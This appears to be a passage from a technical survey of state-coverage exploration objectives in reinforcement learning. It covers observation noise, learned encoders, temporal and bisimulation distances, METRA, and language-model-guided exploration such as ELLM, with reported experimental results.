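The term H(X | S) measures noise, meaning how much the observation varies while the state stays the same. The term H(S | X) measures how uncertain the state remains once the observation is known. Since it is never negative, dropping it gives the guarantee that Zamboni and colleagues prove:

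H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S).

High observation entropy therefore guarantees high state entropy as long as little of it is noise.

The four-room building shows both kinds of error. In the first two rows of the table, the robot observes which room it is in and, in the two right-hand rooms, also sees one of eight random pictures. In the last two rows, it observes only which side of the building it is on. All values are in bits.

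| Observation and policy | H(X) | Noise, H(X given S) | Hidden, H(S given X) | State entropy, H(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room and picture, half the time on the right | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Room and picture, 8/9 of the time on the right | 4.17 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Side only, equal time in all four rooms | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Side only, equal time in one room on each side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the pictures, the policy with the higher observation entropy has the lower state entropy. With sides only, the two policies have the same observation entropy, although one visits twice as many rooms as the other.

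Observation entropy is thus a good stand-in for state entropy when the observations add little noise and hide little of the state. It also works if both errors are large but the same for every policy, as with a screen in every room.

Zamboni and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to maximize the entropy of their observations, then measured the entropy of their true positions. When observations were slightly noisy, these agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true positions. When observations were much noisier, their observation entropy was still high, but their position entropy was far below that of the agents trained on true positions.

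Knowing how the sensors work can help. Zamboni and colleagues tested an agent in a grid where observations were almost random in one part and almost exact in another. They subtracted a penalty for unreliable observations from the agent's score. The agent then spent more time where its observations were reliable, and the entropy of its positions came closer to the ideal.

That experiment is the main support for the penalty, because the penalty's derivation uses a bound that does not hold in general. Under this bound, state entropy can exceed observation entropy by at most the logarithm of the largest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities. But if all four rooms look identical, state entropy can be 2 bits while observation entropy is 0. The largest singular value is then 2, so the bound would allow a difference of only 1 bit.

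The companion paper, *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a rescue robot that must search the ground for an injured person. If the robot maximizes the entropy of its camera images, it can do well by turning the camera in every direction without going far. Zamboni and colleagues want it to maximize the entropy of its position instead.

Since the robot cannot observe its position directly, Zamboni and colleagues have it keep a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update that belief after every action and observation. The robot then maximizes the entropy of states drawn from its beliefs. It could raise this entropy by staying unsure where it is, because it would then draw many different states without visiting them, so the method also penalizes uncertain beliefs.

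In most of their grid worlds, agents with this penalty reached higher position entropy than agents that maximized observation entropy. The advantage appeared when observations were noisy or revealed only the room or the side of the grid. When the noise was small and movements were reliable, all the methods worked about equally well.

Someone still has to choose the set of states that beliefs range over. A complete description of the rescue robot's environment includes the direction of its camera, because that affects what the robot will see next. With that description, the robot would get some reward for turning its camera even if it knew the full state perfectly. The reason to leave out the camera's direction is that the rescuers care about the ground the robot covers.

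The inequality also applies to embeddings that take finitely many values. If Z is the embedding, H(S) is at least H(Z) − H(Z | S). A good encoder reduces the noise by dropping the lamp and the pictures, but it must keep the key, which is part of the state. The result is less direct for continuous embeddings because their differential entropy also depends on how the encoder stretches distances.

### When the encoder changes during training

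A fixed encoder always gives the same distance between two images, but one that keeps learning can place them close together early in training and far apart later. The agent's score can then change even if its behaviour stays the same.

If an encoder update doubles all the distances in a 15-dimensional embedding space, the size APT uses, the nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy rises by 15 × ln 2, or about 10.4 nats, although the agent has visited nothing new. APT limits this effect by keeping each number in the embedding between −1 and 1 and by dividing rewards by their running average. Neither step helps when the encoder stretches one region and compresses another. If the encoder learns to distinguish images of a room that it used to embed close together, that room suddenly becomes rewarding.

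Exploration rewards change during training even with a fixed encoder, because places lose their novelty. Burda and colleagues regard this as unavoidable but recommend minimizing changes in the features. Changes in the features make learning harder because the agent's estimates of future reward partly reflect older versions of the encoder. Liu and Abbeel also list the changing reward as a challenge for APT.

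The encoder and the policy also affect each other through the data. Yarats and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, because an agent needs a good encoder to collect the varied data that a good encoder must be trained on. If an agent has seen only one wing of a building, its encoder may represent the other wing poorly, which can give the agent less reason to go there. On a task where a simulated walker learns to run, the methods that Yarats and colleagues compared with Proto-RL did worse after longer pre-training. They take this as a sign of how easily an encoder can overfit to the places the agent has already explored.

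Another concern is that contrastive learning tends to spread embeddings evenly over a sphere, which in the extreme would give every policy nearly the same entropy reward. Liu and Abbeel therefore tested whether this reward still made a difference on the game *Ms. Pac-Man* by replacing it with a simple reward for staying alive and training for five million steps. The agent with the entropy reward visited nearly 27 times as many distinct states of the game's memory. It also scored 687 points, compared with 364, before any training on the game's own score. In this game, at least, the encoder had not removed the differences that the entropy reward depends on.

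Training the encoder first and then freezing it would remove the drift. Seo and colleagues suggest this for visually complex environments, but note that it requires data from a wide range of states, which is hard to collect before the agent has explored. Burda and colleagues considered collecting it with random actions, but objected that most of it would come from near the starting point.

A rising entropy curve during training can therefore mean that the agent is ranging more widely, that the encoder is spreading its outputs further apart, or both. Researchers can separate these explanations with a measure that stays fixed throughout training. Seo and colleagues used Hopper's joint readings, while Yarats and colleagues divided the simulator's true state into bins. By the binned measure, Proto-RL's visits had higher entropy than those of the other methods tested. Both checks needed access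 to the simulator's internal state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

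## Distances derived from the environment's dynamics

Two points lie one metre apart on either side of a long wall, and a robot needs 40 steps to walk from one to the other. Their coordinates differ by a metre, and a camera facing the wall might take almost the same picture at both. The number of steps seems a better guide to how different the two places are for the robot. The argument for measuring coverage in this way has three premises:

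1. How states lead to one another is a fact about the environment, not about how someone records it.
2. A distance built from this fact alone survives any renaming of the states and any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.
3. A coverage score needs nothing else from the description except a distance.

If all three are true, coverage measured in steps is less arbitrary than coverage measured in pixels or metres. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) states the first two, but the third usually goes unstated.

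Renaming states does not change the number of steps between them. If a sequence of actions leads from x to y in 40 steps, it also leads from the new name of x to the new name of y in 40 steps. A change of coordinates is a kind of renaming, so a robot needs the same number of steps to get from rest to half its top speed whether its log records speed or kinetic energy. If a designer converts these distances into similarities, the similarity-sensitive entropy no longer depends on the choice of coordinates.

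### Temporal distance

Park and colleagues define the temporal distance from x to y as the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from x to y. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 60 to climb back up a ramp, the distance is 1 going down and 60 going up. Temporal distance is a quasimetric, which means that it need not be symmetric but obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route.

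Most similarity functions are symmetric, so a designer has to combine the distances in the two directions into one. Park and colleagues' method uses the smaller distance. In Geometric Entropy Maximisation, Guo and colleagues in effect average the two, treating a one-way move roughly like a two-way move with half the probability. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared symmetric and asymmetric versions of their method. They found that agents did almost equally well with both, and they attribute this to most moves in their environments being reversible.

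Using the smaller of the two directed distances between a pair of states is riskier where moves are irreversible. The bottom of a pit with no way out is one step from the edge, so the two states count as close, although an agent that falls in can never leave.

Chance complicates the definition, because a trip may take 5 steps on one occasion and 50 on another. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, point out that earlier distances for such environments violated the triangle inequality, and propose one that satisfies it. Fix a policy and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight, and let

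p(y | x) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ P(the agent is in y after k steps from x).

The successor distance is then

d(x, y) = log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)].

This is easier to interpret in terms of T, the number of steps the policy takes to reach y for the first time. After arriving, the agent behaves as if it had started in y, except that everything happens T steps later. Hence p(y | x) is p(y | y) multiplied by the average of γᵀ, and

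d(x, y) = −log E[γᵀ].

A trip that always takes n steps has distance n log(1/γ). The triangle inequality holds because an agent going from x to z reaches z no later than it would by going through y first.

### Reachability, successor, Laplacian and inverse-dynamics features

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, ask only whether an agent can get from one observation to another within k steps. They train a network on pairs of images from an agent's runs, labelled "reachable" if the images are at most k steps apart and "unreachable" if they are much further apart. During a run, the agent keeps a memory of images and earns a bonus when few or none of them are within reach of the current one.

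In simulated mazes without task reward, these agents covered at least four times as much floor as agents rewarded for prediction errors on inverse-dynamics features. In navigation tasks, the agents rewarded for prediction errors learned to keep firing a weapon, which produced images that were hard to predict.

Successor features describe a state by what follows it. In the simplest version, they list how often a policy goes on to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Two states are close if the policy tends to visit the same states after either one.

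Laplacian features come from the graph that links each state to those one step away. They are non-constant functions on the states that change as little as possible along the links. If a narrow door joins two large rooms, the first such function is nearly constant within each room but differs between the rooms. Laplacian features therefore separate regions with few connections between them, even if the regions are only a few steps apart. Jiang and colleagues note that learning these features can be unstable.

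A network learns inverse-dynamics features by predicting the agent's action from the states before and after it. These features single out what the agent affects, but they do not give a reliable distance between states. Suppose a robot in a corridor can step left, step right or stay, and its encoder records only the cell number modulo 3. Stepping right adds 1 to this value, stepping left subtracts 1, and staying leaves it unchanged, so the network can predict every action perfectly even though cells 0 and 300 have the same embedding.

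Jiang and colleagues compared three distances learned from 100 runs of 50 steps in a spiral maze on a 17 by 17 grid. Distances between inverse-dynamics embeddings did not rise smoothly along the spiral. A reachability classifier identified nearby cells, but its output was similar for most of the others. The successor distance closely matched the true order of the cells.

### Bisimulation metrics without reward

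Bisimulation metrics treat two states as similar if they yield similar rewards and lead to similar states. The standard version is the solution of

d(x, y) = maxₐ { (1 − c) |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + c W(P(· | x, a), P(· | y, a)) },

where R is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next state, and c is a number between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, with distances between states measured by d itself.

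For an agent without any reward, this metric is zero everywhere. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. W is an average of such distances, so it cannot exceed D, and the equation gives

D ≤ (1 − c)(R_max − R_min) + cD.

Hence D ≤ R_max − R_min. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves a general form of this bound. If there is no reward, the bound is zero, so all states have similarity 1 to one another and every policy has a similarity-sensitive entropy of zero. This makes sense for a metric that groups states by their relevance to a task, since without a task no difference between states is relevant.

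A similar failure can occur when there is a task. Practical methods often compare only the average rewards that the current policy receives, so until the agent finds a reward, the distance is zero between all states, whatever the environment looks like. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that with zero reward, an encoder can satisfy the training objective perfectly by giving every state the same embedding. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces differences in reward with differences in predicted reward, and proves that this prevents the collapse in regions where the reward is zero.

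Agents without a task need a substitute for the reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add a curiosity reward for prediction errors and train the embeddings to predict the agent's actions. Predicting actions works without any reward, because an encoder that gave all states the same embedding could not distinguish between actions. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases the whole metric on controllability, meaning how actions affect the environment now and later. The metric averages over actions, so it does not depend on a particular policy.

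### How METRA works

METRA, the method of Park and colleagues, trains one policy to perform many behaviours, or skills. At the start of each run, it draws a random vector z, which the policy receives as an extra input throughout.

Earlier methods maximized the mutual information between the skill and the states visited, which depends only on how well an observer could tell the skills apart. A robot that raises its left leg for one skill and its right leg for another earns 1 bit. It also earns 1 bit if it walks to opposite ends of a hall. Park and colleagues replace mutual information with a quantity based on the Wasserstein distance, so that skills leading to distant states score higher. After some simplifications, the problem is to maximize

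E[ Σ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z ]

over both the policy and the encoder φ, subject to

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

At each step, the agent earns reward for moving its embedding in the direction of z. When these rewards are summed over a run, the intermediate embeddings cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. The agent therefore maximizes its total reward by ending as far as possible from its start in the direction of z, measured in embedding space.

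The constraint bounds the distance between two states' embeddings by their temporal distance. Each step moves the embedding by at most 1, so the embeddings at the two ends of a 40-step path are at most 40 apart. The points on either side of the wall can thus have very different embeddings, although they are only a metre apart. The encoder has few dimensions, and using them for differences that take many steps to produce improves its training objective most. If a simulated robot can reach any leg position in 5 steps but needs 200 to cross the floor, a two-dimensional encoder should mostly represent the robot's location.

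Training alternates between collecting runs, adjusting the encoder and improving the policy. A penalty grows when successive embeddings are too far apart and shrinks otherwise.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 other methods on five simulated robots. Two received joint readings and positions, and the other three received only camera images. METRA was the only method that learned to move both a four-legged robot and a humanoid in varied ways from images. It had the highest state coverage in most environments, measured in hand-chosen coordinates. It also did best on five goal-reaching tasks without further training, by choosing the skill that pointed from the current state's embedding towards the goal's.

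Park and colleagues coloured the floor for the two image-based walking robots so that the agent could tell where it was. On a uniform floor, places far apart would look identical, and an encoder given only the current image could not distinguish them. METRA assumes that the agent observes the full state, and the coloured floor helped to satisfy this assumption.

### Evidence from later methods

Because METRA changes both the objective and the distance, its results do not isolate the effect of the distance. Le Tolguenec and colleagues provide a closer comparison by testing two versions of their method, one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the other on temporal distance. The table shows how much of a grid over the robot's position each agent visited, as a percentage of the best single run by any method. APT measures distances between learned image or state embeddings.

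| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler version | 1.2 | 29.8 | 8.6 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Temporal-distance version | 78.4 | 40.3 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 74.9 |
| METRA | 23.5 | 73.8 | 37.5 | 88.4 | 36.9 |
| APT | 7.7 | 93.4 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 55.4 |

Temporal distance helped with all five robots, and helped greatly with Ant. But APT, which does not use temporal distance, covered the most with HalfCheetah. APT also did significantly better than either version on two tasks in which a robot arm must push or slide an object. The grid does not count new leg positions, so it favours methods that reward travel.

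Jiang and colleagues use the successor distance in a different reward. At each step, the agent's reward is the distance to its current state from the closest earlier state in the same run. They added this to a rare task reward and tested it in MiniGrid levels that change from run to run. In the hardest level, where the agent must find a hidden key and move a ball that blocks a door, the agent came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps, about half as many as with NovelD, the strongest competitor, which is based on visit counts.

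Another experiment kept the reward formula and changed only the distance. Inverse-dynamics features did about as well as temporal distance in a level with one key and one door, but temporal distance did better in a more complicated level. The benefit of an accurate distance therefore seems to depend on how many states there are to distinguish.

In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward agents for entering situations from which the future is hard to predict. A network learns to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn at random from the agent's records. The reward is high when the network detects little connection between the present and the future. Mohamed and colleagues report better coverage than earlier methods in mazes, robot manipulation and a survival game.

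*ChronoSRL* (2026) trains distances directly on recorded travel times. If a trip took τ steps, its target distance is τ log(1/γ), so a distance of 1 corresponds to about 1,000 steps when γ = 0.999.

### What the number of steps depends on

The number of steps between two states depends on what the agent can do as well as on the environment. Suppose an engineer gives the robot a ladder, so that it can cross the wall in 4 steps instead of 40. The two sides become much closer, while distances elsewhere stay the same. This is reasonable if the score is meant to reflect what this robot can do. But two robots that follow the same route can get different scores because only one of them has a ladder.

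The designer also chooses the length of a step. Savinov and colleagues follow common practice and repeat each action four times before the agent chooses again. If the robot's walk round the wall is measured in units of four steps, the distance falls from 40 to about 10. The designer must then adjust the scale of the similarity to match, as with a switch from metres to feet.

The designer must also choose γ, which sets the time horizon of the successor distance. With γ = 0.99, the two sides of the wall are 0.40 apart and have a similarity of 0.67. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.04 apart and have a similarity of 0.96, so they count as almost the same place.

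Changing γ can reverse which of two places is farther away. Suppose a robot can reach a cave in 10 steps, but half of its attempts end in a pit it never escapes. It can reach a tower in exactly 100 steps without risk.

| Discount factor | Distance to the cave | Distance to the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The cave is closer with the shorter horizon and the tower is closer with the longer one, even though neither the states nor the robot's abilities have changed.

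Learned distances can also depend on the policy that collected the data. The successor distance is defined for a given policy, and Savinov and colleagues train one version of their classifier on random actions. In a long corridor, a robot that steps left or right at random needs 1,600 steps on average to get 40 cells from its starting point. It also takes longer to leave a large room than a short corridor, even if the exit is equally near. Distances learned from random actions can therefore rank states differently than shortest-path distances do, as well as differ in size.

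If the data come from an agent that is still learning, the distances change as its behaviour changes, as they do with a trained image encoder. There are also no data for trips the agent has never made. *ChronoSRL* assumes that unconnected pairs of states are at least a chosen number of steps apart.

The size of the encoder also affects the distances between states. In *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020) measure novelty by the distance between embeddings, which a network learns partly by predicting the effects of actions. They use the smallest number of dimensions that they think can represent the environment's dynamics. In a simple grid, they want the encoder to record only the agent's position. In a maze with a key, they use three dimensions, and the encoder learns to separate states in which the agent has the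 key from those in which it does not. Pixel distance could easily miss this distinction, but the encoder can represent it partly because the designers used their understanding of the maze to choose the number of dimensions.

Renaming states leaves temporal distance unchanged only if the new names distinguish the same states. Merging two states can create a shortcut that neither had before. In a continuous space, an agent with imprecise control almost never reaches an exact point, so the designer must choose how close counts as arriving and which coordinates to measure that in. Tolerances of 10 centimetres and 10 pixels can give different temporal distances, even though both distances are counted in steps.

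### Distances do not supply weights

Temporal distances alone don't determine how the agent should divide its time. Suppose states A and B are one step apart, and C is ten steps from both, in either direction. Maximizing similarity-sensitive entropy gives C more than a third of the time, but the exact share depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. If d is the distance in steps, C's share is 41% when similarity is e^(−d) and 48% when it is e^(−d/10).

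METRA's objective instead rewards the agent for how far it gets from its start, regardless of how evenly it divides its time along the way. Two agents that end in the same place earn the same reward, even if one walked there directly and the other explored every side room first.

If the states form a ring and all have the same connections, then by symmetry a rule that uses only these connections has no basis for favouring one state over another, much as in Jaynes's argument about chords. This reasoning doesn't apply to most buildings because they lack this symmetry.

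Mohamed and colleagues take the weights from the agent's past runs. If their network learns perfectly, the average reward for an action is −D(p‖m), where p is the distribution of states that follow the action and m is the distribution of future states in all the recorded runs. This is the entropy of p relative to m, so it doesn't change with the coordinates. But m changes as the agent records new runs, so two agents in the same building can earn different rewards for the same action if they have been to different places.

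Temporal distance still removes much of the designer's freedom. Instead of assigning a weight to every state, the designer chooses a formula, a scale and a horizon. But these choices can change which policy is best, so a coverage score needs more than a distance.

### Random pictures and control

Temporal distance does not automatically filter out random detail. In the four-room building with the random screens, a robot waits 8 steps on average for a particular one of the eight pictures. If it can walk to the next room in one step, two pictures in the same room are farther apart than two adjacent rooms. With a thousand pictures, the average wait would be 1,000 steps. The successor distance hardly helps, because with γ = 0.99 the distance between two pictures is about the same as for a walk of 7.7 steps.

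The definition based on the smallest possible number of steps gives a different result. Any picture might appear next, so all pictures in a room are one step apart, however many there are. METRA's constraint therefore allows a change of picture to move the embedding by at most 1. In a large building, this is small compared with the distances between rooms. In the four-room building, the next room is also one step away, so the constraint allows a change of picture to count as much as a change of room.

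Temporal methods have done well in experiments with noise. When Jiang and colleagues added fresh random noise to every observation in MiniGrid, NovelD failed completely, while agents using temporal distance still performed well and beat two methods based on other learned similarities. But this noise never repeats exactly, so the network cannot learn how long a particular noisy observation takes to return, and it probably learns to ignore the noise. Eight recurring pictures are a harder test because a network can learn to recognize each one.

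Mohamed and colleagues found that a noisy television did not affect their agents' performance. Their reward compares how likely a future state is after the current one with how likely it is in general. If the screen shows one of eight pictures uniformly at random at each step, each picture has a probability of 1/8 in both cases, and the two cancel. They would not cancel if each picture stayed on the screen for 50 steps, because the current picture would then help to predict the next few.

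A common reply is to keep only what the agent can control. The robot's actions do not affect which picture appears, so a perfect filter of this kind would merge all the pictures in a room into one state. The robot would then divide its time evenly between the two sides of the building again.

Such a filter can also remove things that matter, such as a drawbridge that opens and closes on a timetable. The robot cannot move the bridge, but the bridge determines whether the robot can cross the river. Features that predict only the next action are unlikely to represent the bridge until the robot is next to it. A model that predicts actions over several steps can look further ahead, but *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* points out that someone must choose the number of steps and that such models can fail when the dynamics are periodic. The paper's own metric, which follows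 the effects of actions through time, should do better with the bridge. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn more generally that discarding apparently irrelevant information could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations.

The opposite error is to keep irrelevant details because the agent controls them. Savinov and colleagues argue that switching a television to a random picture should not count as exploration, since the new picture is only one step from the old one. This argument does not cover a remote control that moves one channel at a time through a loop of 100 channels. The farthest channel is then 50 presses away, so temporal distance would rate it as farther than the other side of the wall, which is 40 steps away. A filter for controllability would also keep the channels, because the robot controls them completely.

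## Language and foundation-model embeddings

Some exploration methods count two scenes as the same state if they get the same description in words. Most people would describe a television as a television whichever channel was on, so with descriptions of this kind an agent gains nothing by changing channels.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The agent receives an observation, usually a camera image.
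2. A captioner turns it into a sentence, such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed." The captioner is either a program that reads the simulator's internal state or a neural network.
3. A text encoder, already trained on a large body of writing, turns the sentence into a vector.
4. The agent earns a reward that grows with the distance between this vector and the vectors of earlier scenes.

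Models such as CLIP can embed the camera's view directly, without a caption. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and is trained to place each image close to its caption, so two views that people would describe alike should end up close together. CLIP is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many purposes. Unlike the encoders of APT and Proto-RL, it doesn't need training images from the agent's environment.

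Captions coarse-grain observations, and whether they filter out noise depends on how much detail the captioner includes. In the building with four rooms, suppose the caption is "an empty room" on the left and "a room with a screen" on the right. The random pictures then no longer affect the score, but the two rooms on each side also share a caption, so a robot that visits only one room on each side can therefore get the maximum score of 1 bit. A more detailed captioner might produce "a screen showing a horse". There are then nine captions, eight of them for the right-hand side, and a robot that spreads its time evenly over the captions again spends 8/9 of it with the screens.

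### Captions with and without their meaning

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested this procedure in two simulated 3D environments. Playroom is a house full of toys and furniture, where the agent gets a task reward for lifting, placing or finding an object. City is a town of shops, parks and buildings, with no task reward. The captions and pretrained embeddings affected only the exploration reward, and the policy took images as input.

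Some of the agents used Never Give Up, an earlier method that stores embeddings during a run and rewards the agent for reaching states far from their nearest stored neighbours. This resembles APT's reward, but the memory starts empty in every run, and the method rewards novelty within the run rather than maximizing entropy. Other agents used random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network and uses the remaining error as the agent's reward. The error shrinks for inputs that occur often, so the method rewards novelty over the whole of training, but it doesn't maximize entropy either.

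Captions might help merely because there are fewer of them than images. Consistent with this, agents learned the lifting task 33% faster with random network distillation on captions than on images. To test whether meaning also matters, Tam and colleagues trained a network to caption images and rewarded agents for reaching scenes whose captions it predicted poorly. They then repeated the experiment with shuffled captions. To shuffle them, they ordered the images by a random network's output, divided the output range into intervals, and assigned one of the original captions to each interval. They sized the intervals so that each caption appeared about as often as before. Images with similar random features therefore shared a caption, regardless of what they showed.

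Agents did better with the true captions. With the shuffled ones, they still learned to lift objects faster than with random network distillation on images, but they failed at placing and finding them. Tam and colleagues had matched the caption frequencies on the visits of an agent trained with the true captions, so the Shannon entropy of that agent's visits is nearly the same under both sets. Entropy therefore can't be used to tell which set is more useful. However, the experiment compares language only with a random grouping of images, which is a weak alternative.

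In one further control, ImageNet features helped agents lift and place objects but hindered them in finding objects, where the scenes were more complex. In another, Tam and colleagues froze inverse-dynamics features from a fully trained agent, and a new agent using them learned no faster than one whose features changed during training. Stability therefore does not fully explain the advantage of the language-based embeddings, which were also frozen. With these embeddings, Never Give Up improved sample efficiency by 50 to 70% on lifting and placing and by 18 to 38% on finding.

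In City, they divided the map into 1,024 squares, not all of them reachable, and counted how many the agent visited in a run.

| What the reward compares | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| The true grid square | 539 |
| The true coordinates | 346 |
| Text embeddings of captions | 225 to 241 |
| Image embeddings from models trained on captions | 153 to 162 |
| ImageNet features | 111 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 83 |
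| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |

Text embeddings led to nearly three times the coverage of inverse-dynamics features, even though the captions in City do not identify locations. Fire hydrants in two different parks can have the same caption. Captions probably helped because an agent that turns on the spot soon runs out of new ones and has to travel to find more.

The first two rows show two ways of representing an agent's exact location in its reward. One agent's reward compared coordinates, while the other's treated each square as a separate state. The second agent visited 56% more squares, and its reward used the same list of states as the evaluation.

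### Goals that a language model suggests

Describing states in words does not stop an agent from collecting pointless novelty. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that works through every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. The paper's method, ELLM, also uses a language model to choose which changes earn a reward.

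At each step, a captioner describes the scene, and the language model suggests things to do, such as "chop tree" or "drink water". After the agent acts, a second captioner describes what it did. A text encoder compares this description with each suggestion, and if the highest similarity is high enough, the agent earns a reward equal to it. Each goal earns a reward only once per run, so a behavior counts as new when it achieves a currently suggested goal for the first time in that run. ELLM does not maximize entropy, and a difference between two states affects the reward only if it changes the suggestions or their achievement.

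Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with Codex as the language model. They replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with verb-noun combinations, which gave 260 possible actions, many of them nonsensical. Without any task reward, ELLM agents unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per run. Agents rewarded for every sensible goal possible at the time unlocked about 9, and agents trained with APT or random network distillation unlocked fewer than 3.

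A comparison agent did the same. It earned a reward the first time in each run that it carried out any verb-noun combination in front of the right object, including "drink tree". This agent had a verbal description of its behaviour and a reward for novelty, but no means of selecting which novelty was worthwhile. ELLM's advantage over it must therefore come mainly from the selection of goals, which in state marginal matching corresponds to the language model supplying the weights.

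These weights suited the test well. Crafter's achievements are themselves things that a designer thought worth doing, and the internet text used to train a language model presumably includes a good deal about Minecraft. The prompt also contained seven example suggestions, which covered six of the ten sensible actions that earned ELLM agents a reward.

In Housekeep, a robot in a simulated house must put misplaced objects where they belong, and people's answers about where things should go determine which placements are correct. In judging whether each object belonged in each place, the language model rejected at least 87% of the wrong places in all four test scenes but accepted only 50 to 88% of the right ones. During pretraining, ELLM led to more correct placements than the other methods in three of the four scenes, with much higher success in the two where the language model was more accurate.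 Some of the model's supposed errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table, and people also disagree about which arrangements are worth reaching.

### What a caption leaves out

The case for language embeddings is strongest where pixels fail to separate important changes from trivial ones. A caption is more likely to include a robot picking up a key than a lamp dimming. People use words to mark the differences that matter to them, so a new caption is more likely to indicate something useful than a new pattern of pixels.

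Language can merge states whose differences matter for one task and not for another. The phrase "a closed door" can describe both a locked door and an unlocked one, even though the difference can decide whether half the building is accessible. Crafter's captioner lists which kinds of object are visible, but not how many there are or how they are arranged. Du and colleagues point out that even a highly skilled ELLM agent could not have learned beforehand to plant two plants in a row, one of the later tasks, because the captions cannot express that arrangement.

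In other cases the vocabulary is adequate but the matching or the suggestions fail:

- Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs for mining stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent the agent from learning a key skill.
- The description "mine stone" came from the action the agent attempted. An agent standing in front of a stone could therefore earn the reward without a pickaxe. A successful attempt and a futile one had the same caption, although only one of them yields stone.
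- With a captioner trained partly on human descriptions, the reward missed 11% of achievements on average but every instance of "chop grass". People had described the result, collecting a sapling, rather than the action. The reward also often credited the agent with achievements it had not unlocked, usually because their names shared a word such as "wood" or "stone".

The trained captioner reduced the number of achievements, but ELLM still performed fairly well. Its errors thus distort the space without making it useless.

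Du and colleagues also tested a different prompt, which replaced the original examples with more detailed instructions and only two example suggestions. The share of suggestions that were sensible and achievable fell from 65% to 34%, and the share that the game does not allow rose from 5% to 25%. Among the goals that earned a reward, the share that violated common sense rose from 32% to 55%. So with the model and game unchanged, the new prompt substantially changed which behaviours were rewarded, much as Halpern and Koller's probabilities changed with the available words. Agents still unlocked about as many achievements as before, perhaps because the list still included the useful goals along with more useless ones.

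A model can also fail to recognize the parts of an image that matter for the task. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, on seven Atari games, using images as input. In *Freeway*, it recognized the player's character and the goal, and scored 21 points, compared with 29.6 for a human. In *Venture*, it failed to identify the player's character, a small pink square, and scored 0. If a captioner made the same mistake, the character could cross the whole screen without changing the caption.

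Sasso and colleagues found that the wording of instructions affects exploration even when the model chooses the actions itself. When choosing between levers with unknown chances of success, models explored better if told to find out which lever was best than if told to pull the best one.

Newer models will probably miss fewer small objects, but even a captioner that recognizes everything in a scene has to leave most of it out of a short sentence.

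### Interest and surprise in vision-language models

More recent work often uses vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *SENSEI* (2025) uses one to compare images by how interesting they are, and trains a smaller network to reproduce these judgements as a reward. It combines this reward with a second one for states where the agent's own model of the environment is uncertain. The agent first heads for interesting states and then explores from there.

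The interest reward weights states rather than merging them, much as ELLM's suggestions do. The second reward encourages novelty, but it measures uncertainty rather than how evenly the agent divides its time, so the method does not maximize state entropy. In both test environments, the agent collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, an earlier method that *SENSEI* describes as the state of the art. This supports the choice of interesting states for those tasks, but the vision-language model can still give a low score to a scene that matters for progress, such as one containing the switch that opens the next room.

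*What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies curiosity to agents that are vision-language models. Before acting, the agent writes a prediction, for example that a box will end up in the same row as its target. A small network called a projector converts the model's internal vector for this prediction into a predicted image embedding. The agent's reward grows with the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of the next image, both scaled to length one.

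Here, a situation counts as new when the words and image do not match, however often the agent has been in it. The reward is a prediction error, so it does not maximize entropy. It also depends on the projector, which learns quickly. Li and colleagues report that the reward can vanish early because the projector has learned to rely on superficial visual features, a problem they call curiosity drain. They reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stops changing, which makes familiar states rewarding again even though the states themselves have not changed.

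With sparse task rewards, a method using this form of curiosity scored an average of 0.80 across five kinds of task, compared with 0.76 for a similar method without it. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the success rate rose from 61% to 74%. These results measure task performance, not how many different states the agents visited.

### Novel answers in language-model training

A language model learning to solve mathematical problems explores the answers it can generate. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers are correct, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Training also tends to narrow the model to a few ways of solving each problem.

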